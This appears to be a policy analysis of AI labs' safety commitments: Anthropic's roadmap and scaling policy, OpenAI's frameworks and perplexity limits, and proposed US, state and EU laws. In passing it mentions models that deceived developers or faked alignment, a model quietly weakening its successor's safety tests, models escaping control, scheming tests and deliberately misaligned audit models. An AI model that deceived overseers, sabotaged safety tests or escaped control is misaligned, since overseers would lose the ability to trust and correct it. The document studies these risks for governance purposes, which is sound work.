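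OpenAI clearly had resources for safety once a need became urgent. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. That is a share of a much smaller total than in the 2023 pledge, and monitoring is a safeguard, not alignment research. The monitoring was urgent because OpenAI needed it to resume training, whereas it could keep training models without a well-funded superalignment team. OpenAI now wants safety documentation before frontier runs continue, which could make alignment research similarly urgent if the documentation had to include alignment results.

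### Anthropic's Roadmap goals

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of hard commitments on future safeguards. The company sets a date for each goal and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. The table shows Anthropic's own assessment of its record up to 24 November 2026, leaving out two policy goals it added in October.

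| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly" achieved |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Achieved by 8 July |
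| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Measures to keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central logs of AI development, searched by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

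This record is mostly good, and the one delay in security looks like ordinary management. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it so that the same staff could work on broader security improvements, which the company expected to do more good. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It met the new deadline it set, although it had given little attention to the physical security in the original plan.

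Anthropic did not set a new date for the alignment goal. *Previous goals* divides the goal into several parts, and the company reports doing much of what it had planned. It kept its public constitution up to date and ran alignment assessments on its models. It also used interpretability in those assessments, the part it had been only moderately confident about. It dropped its routine review of training data, which had found nothing new.

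Anthropic fell short most clearly in testing its own arguments. It had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its case that its models were aligned, probably by checking whether its assessments could catch models it had deliberately misaligned. It did some of this, but "not as extensively" as it had intended. It had expressed high confidence in the parts of the goal that did not depend on interpretability, which seem to include most of this testing. So the work was a large amount of difficult checking rather than an impossible research problem, and a developer needs such checking most when it relies on a safety argument.

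By 24 November, Anthropic had still not set a new alignment goal to replace the one it had retired, and all that remained was a plan to update its public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Wanting to think further about its alignment goals is a fair reason not to rush out a poor target, but on the day it retired the old goal, Anthropic set dates for two new policy goals, one of them a framework for targeting the pace of AI development.

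The timing is bad because Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its Roadmap goals by then, and it still lists consistent alignment audits and other measures for upholding the constitution among these. But the Roadmap now gives no date by which those audits should be good enough and no way to tell whether they are.

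Anthropic is still running alignment assessments, and in November it moved staff into security, safeguards and alignment. But it currently has no public goal for alignment, and such a goal is meant to keep work going when other projects compete for the same people. A better goal might set a date for publishing how many deliberately misaligned models its auditors can catch. Anthropic could commit to running that test without promising to pass it.

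### Conditions that people might have set in 2020

The five cases all concern promises that a company actually made. Some people also argue for "retroactive" if-then commitments, which would hold developers to conditions they would probably have accepted years ago. For example, a developer might have promised in 2020 to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close. Proponents argue that the developer should therefore act as though it had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers at least agree on what protections are needed and the company has put them in place. They say it should not wait to settle whether a model met the condition, because developers should act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

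The obvious reply is that people can have good reason to change their view of a risk. In 2020, someone might have assumed that an AI system able to deceive its developers could also cause a catastrophe. The first models to deceive their developers were much too weak to cause one, and researchers could learn from them. A pause at that point would have stopped some of that research and prevented little harm. It is also easy in hindsight to pick conditions that models have met and ignore others that they haven't. And because alignment researchers disagree about a lot, a pause that lasted until they agreed might never end.

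This reply works when a developer has learned that a behaviour is less dangerous than it had thought, but it does not cover every weakened promise. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it mainly cited competition, the cost of future safeguards and the lack of government action. It did not claim to have found that the dangers were smaller. Those may be good reasons to change a promise, but they are not evidence that the old condition was wrong.

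When developers replace a condition, they could keep the old one on record, along with the evidence that changed their minds. If a company had written in 2020 that deceptive behaviour would be a reason to stop, it would then have to explain why it no longer thought so. Readers could see whether the company had learned something about the risk or had only found the promise too burdensome to keep.

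## Who decides that the condition is met, and who enforces the response?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also run the company that the response would burden. Outsiders can advise and publish their disagreement, and some laws now penalize developers that break their own published rules. But no outside body has a clear power to declare that a developer has automated AI research and make it respond.

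### Who declares a threshold crossed

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, to criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, unless the report relies heavily on the risks other companies create, in which case the board and the Trust must both approve it. The officer also settles disputes about what the policy means.

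OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar arrangement. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees examines the evidence and advises on a model's capability level and safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these details may change.

Anthropic's staff provide another check. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

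### Why a company might not declare

Suppose that a company would lose C in delays and lost sales if it declared a threshold met. If it stays silent, outsiders will find out with probability q, and the company will then lose P in fines and trust. A company that cared only about these losses would stay silent whenever q × P was less than C. For example, if declaring would set it back six months and exposure would set it back the equivalent of a year, such a company would stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above one half.

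A stronger obligation raises C, so it also makes an honest declaration less likely unless q or P rises too. This can happen without anyone lying. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, a range that includes the threshold of two, so an executive could have chosen a figure below two in good faith. Karnofsky felt this kind of pressure under Anthropic's earlier policy.

Anthropic declared its threshold met anyway, but doing so put little burden on the company, because version 3.4 did not automatically trigger a delay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides an important fact from investors risks lawsuits. OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage, since OpenAI restricted work on the model before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level.

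Executives may also overestimate the financial cost of caution. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced its training delay. One day's trading can't establish that investors liked the delay itself, but the delay evidently didn't cause a sell-off.

### Outside review depends on the company's own answer

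Version 3.4 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require review. The policy gives outside reviewers no say in whether the model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, which is circular. A reviewer may correct a false alarm, but the policy does not require anyone outside the company to check for the more dangerous error of missing a model that has crossed it.

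Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, whatever Anthropic has concluded about the threshold. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. However, a review that the trust requests can be private, and the trust relies largely on Anthropic's briefings to know when to request one.

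Anthropic has also invited more review than its policy requires. The mandatory rule alone would not have revealed METR's view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by the time of the August 2026 report.

Reviewers can't stop a model, even when their review is mandatory. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. Reviewers may publish what they like apart from confidential information, but their influence depends on whether anyone acts on what they say.

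A better rule would require a developer that met an early measure, such as AI leading 10% of its research, to treat the full threshold as met unless an outside reviewer agreed that it was not. Unclear evidence would then count in favour of acting. The specimen commitment needs a rule like this because its first clause does not say who decides whether the developer has met either test. The reviewer named in its fourth clause could decide, provided the developer could not dismiss the reviewer for an unwelcome answer.

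### When rivals are close behind

Anthropic replaced its pause pledge with promises that depend on what its rivals are doing. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Where Anthropic's rivals stand | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
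| Some have or will soon have one, and strong evidence shows that all of these can make such an argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Some have or will soon have one, and at least one of these cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Use its best judgement |

In late 2026, the first case would have been hard to establish, because Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach its threshold. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

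The second case requires every close rival to prove its safety, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If Anthropic had four close rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of proving its safety, the chance that all four would is about 41%. With eight rivals it falls to 17%. Developers also know little about one another's precautions. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complain of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

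With several developers close together, Anthropic would therefore probably be in the third or fourth case and have no firm duty to delay. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, and its six-week delay in November shows that it may pause. But outsiders could not have enforced that delay.

If two developers had this policy and each doubted the other's safety, neither would have to wait, even if both would prefer to slow down together. Each could change that by publishing good evidence of its own safety, since the other might then have to match it. Shared inspections would help for the same reason.

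OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's.

### What existing laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from models that developers use only internally. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of those risks and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

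SB 53 does not require any particular amount of alignment research. But if a developer voluntarily promised such research in its SB 53 framework, the promise would become a legal duty, and could be enforced, for as long as it stayed there.

Developers can avoid this by writing a separate document for the law. Anthropic's scaling policy says the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. The company said its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond the legal requirements, remained the foundation. There are ordinary reasons for keeping a legal filing narrow,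 but this lets a company keep its most ambitious promises out of a regulator's reach.

The fine is also small. If a delay would cost a developer more than $1 million, a single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity and lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also mainly compels disclosure. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois' law adds outside audits, which make it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise. But if a developer has not promised any alignment research, an auditor has nothing to enforce on that point.

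The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring alignment work. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess several severe risks, including loss of control, and set criteria for how much risk they will accept. They must not continue developing or releasing a model while the risk is unacceptable. If restrictions could not contain a misaligned model, the company would have to improve the model's alignment or stop. But each company proposes its own criteria, so a lenient standard could weaken the rule unless the European Commission challenged it. The Act is also mainly concerned with models on the European market, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

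The US government has already restricted AI models without an AI-specific law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. This shows that a government can act quickly, but export controls are poorly suited to restricting automated research, which a company can do without giving customers access to the model.

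### What Congress might add

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called that use of an export law awkward. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) describes his bill of July 2026, which would require AI companies to report incidents to the government and to have a formal plan for responding to them, with steps ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Such a plan could give alignment researchers time after an incident, but it would not make a company begin the research beforehand.

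A bill proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its developer could release it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would check for "scheming behavior" and possible loss of control, among other dangers. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face daily fines for refusing to take part. These tests could reveal an alignment failure that the company had missed. But the bill would only require developers to take part, and because the tests are tied to release, they might miss a model already doing research inside the company.

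The House FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. This power could push a company towards alignment research if the government refused to lift a halt until the company did that research. Its effect would depend heavily on whether "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the ban on superintelligence Sanders wants would carry prison terms of up to 20 years, but the ban would not require any alignment research.

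Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in September 2026. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The threat would have to involve more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

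The draft covers internal use, but the word "imminent" fits automated research poorly. If a model quietly weakens the safety tests for its successor, the harm may come several model generations later, so an evaluator might be convinced of the danger and still be unable to call it imminent. In June, Amodei listed automated research among the risks that should face mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The September draft, as the press described it, did not make automated research itself a ground for suspending a model.

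The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. He added that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it would accept, so a weak first draft does harm even if the company hopes for something stronger.

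### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 would replace each company's private threshold with one that all developers share. Pachocki described the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He would base the limits partly on perplexity because tests of specific tasks soon go out of date, while researchers have tracked perplexity for years.

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers might, for instance,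 agree to stop at 0.70 until they had a better way to monitor their models' reasoning.

He also thinks that AI could produce a large number of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI will also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts this work will advance fast enough to allow the full acceleration.

Pachocki admits that perplexity is a flawed measure because companies test on different data, the score does not correspond to any useful task, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of the progress between them, so it would also have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

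The remaining problem is how far apart to set the perplexity limits. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a minimum, and nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, a small drop in perplexity may bring a large jump in ability. If developers spaced their limits evenly, each step could be riskier than the last.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. This objection matters little here, because Pachocki wants to measure capability rather than truthfulness. A more serious problem is that OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration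 comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argue that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it went far beyond human understanding, so they want limits on how far it exceeds people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They accept that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment" but do not say who would judge.

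OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree on a limit to yearly growth in AI capability. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. The 2026 proposals bring back the agreed limit but not the authority. A shared limit also depends on other developers accepting it. The day after Pachocki's essay appeared, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public response from another developer.

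### Anthropic's legislative principles

Amodei wants Congress to provide the enforcement. His proposals, published hours before Altman and Brockman's post, contain five principles that he calls an "early outline" of possible legislation. They cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes a proposal that would require companies to assess a new model's safety, alignment and security before training it or using it internally. This assessment would therefore come before the model could start work on its successor. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. The proposed waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one is 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency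 could extend it.

The fifth principle comes closest to an if-then commitment on alignment research. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a power to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. A developer whose alignment methods had fallen behind might be unable to train its next model until they caught up. Its rivals would face the same rule, so a competitor's carelessness would no longer excuse it from the duty. But the law would have to define a "matching" improvement, and if better security alone counted, a developer might still neglect alignment.

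These principles are much stronger than Anthropic's September draft, which tied suspension to an imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Until Anthropic turns this into a new draft, no one can tell how much of it the company would support in detail.

Some critics want a ban instead, while others fear the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei does not explain who would restrain the officials with power over AI. He also thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would help those companies shut out competitors. The first objection applies to any body that can stop a model. The court order in Anthropic's September draft was one safeguard against abuse, although a judge might take too long if research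 were accelerating. Limiting the rules to the few largest developers would partly answer the second objection, but those developers would still strongly influence the rules.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would constrain companies. He thinks a company that wanted to could easily write a risk report that met the letter of the law, and that tests and audits achieve little unless a bad result has consequences.

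Embedded evaluators could make such evasion harder, because they would work inside the company with access like an employee's. This would raise q in the earlier formula, the chance that someone finds out. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this access in September 2026, but according to Mowshowitz, neither has provided it in full, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The restrictions matter for judging whether a company has automated its research, because the newest evidence may come from models it has not released, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic.
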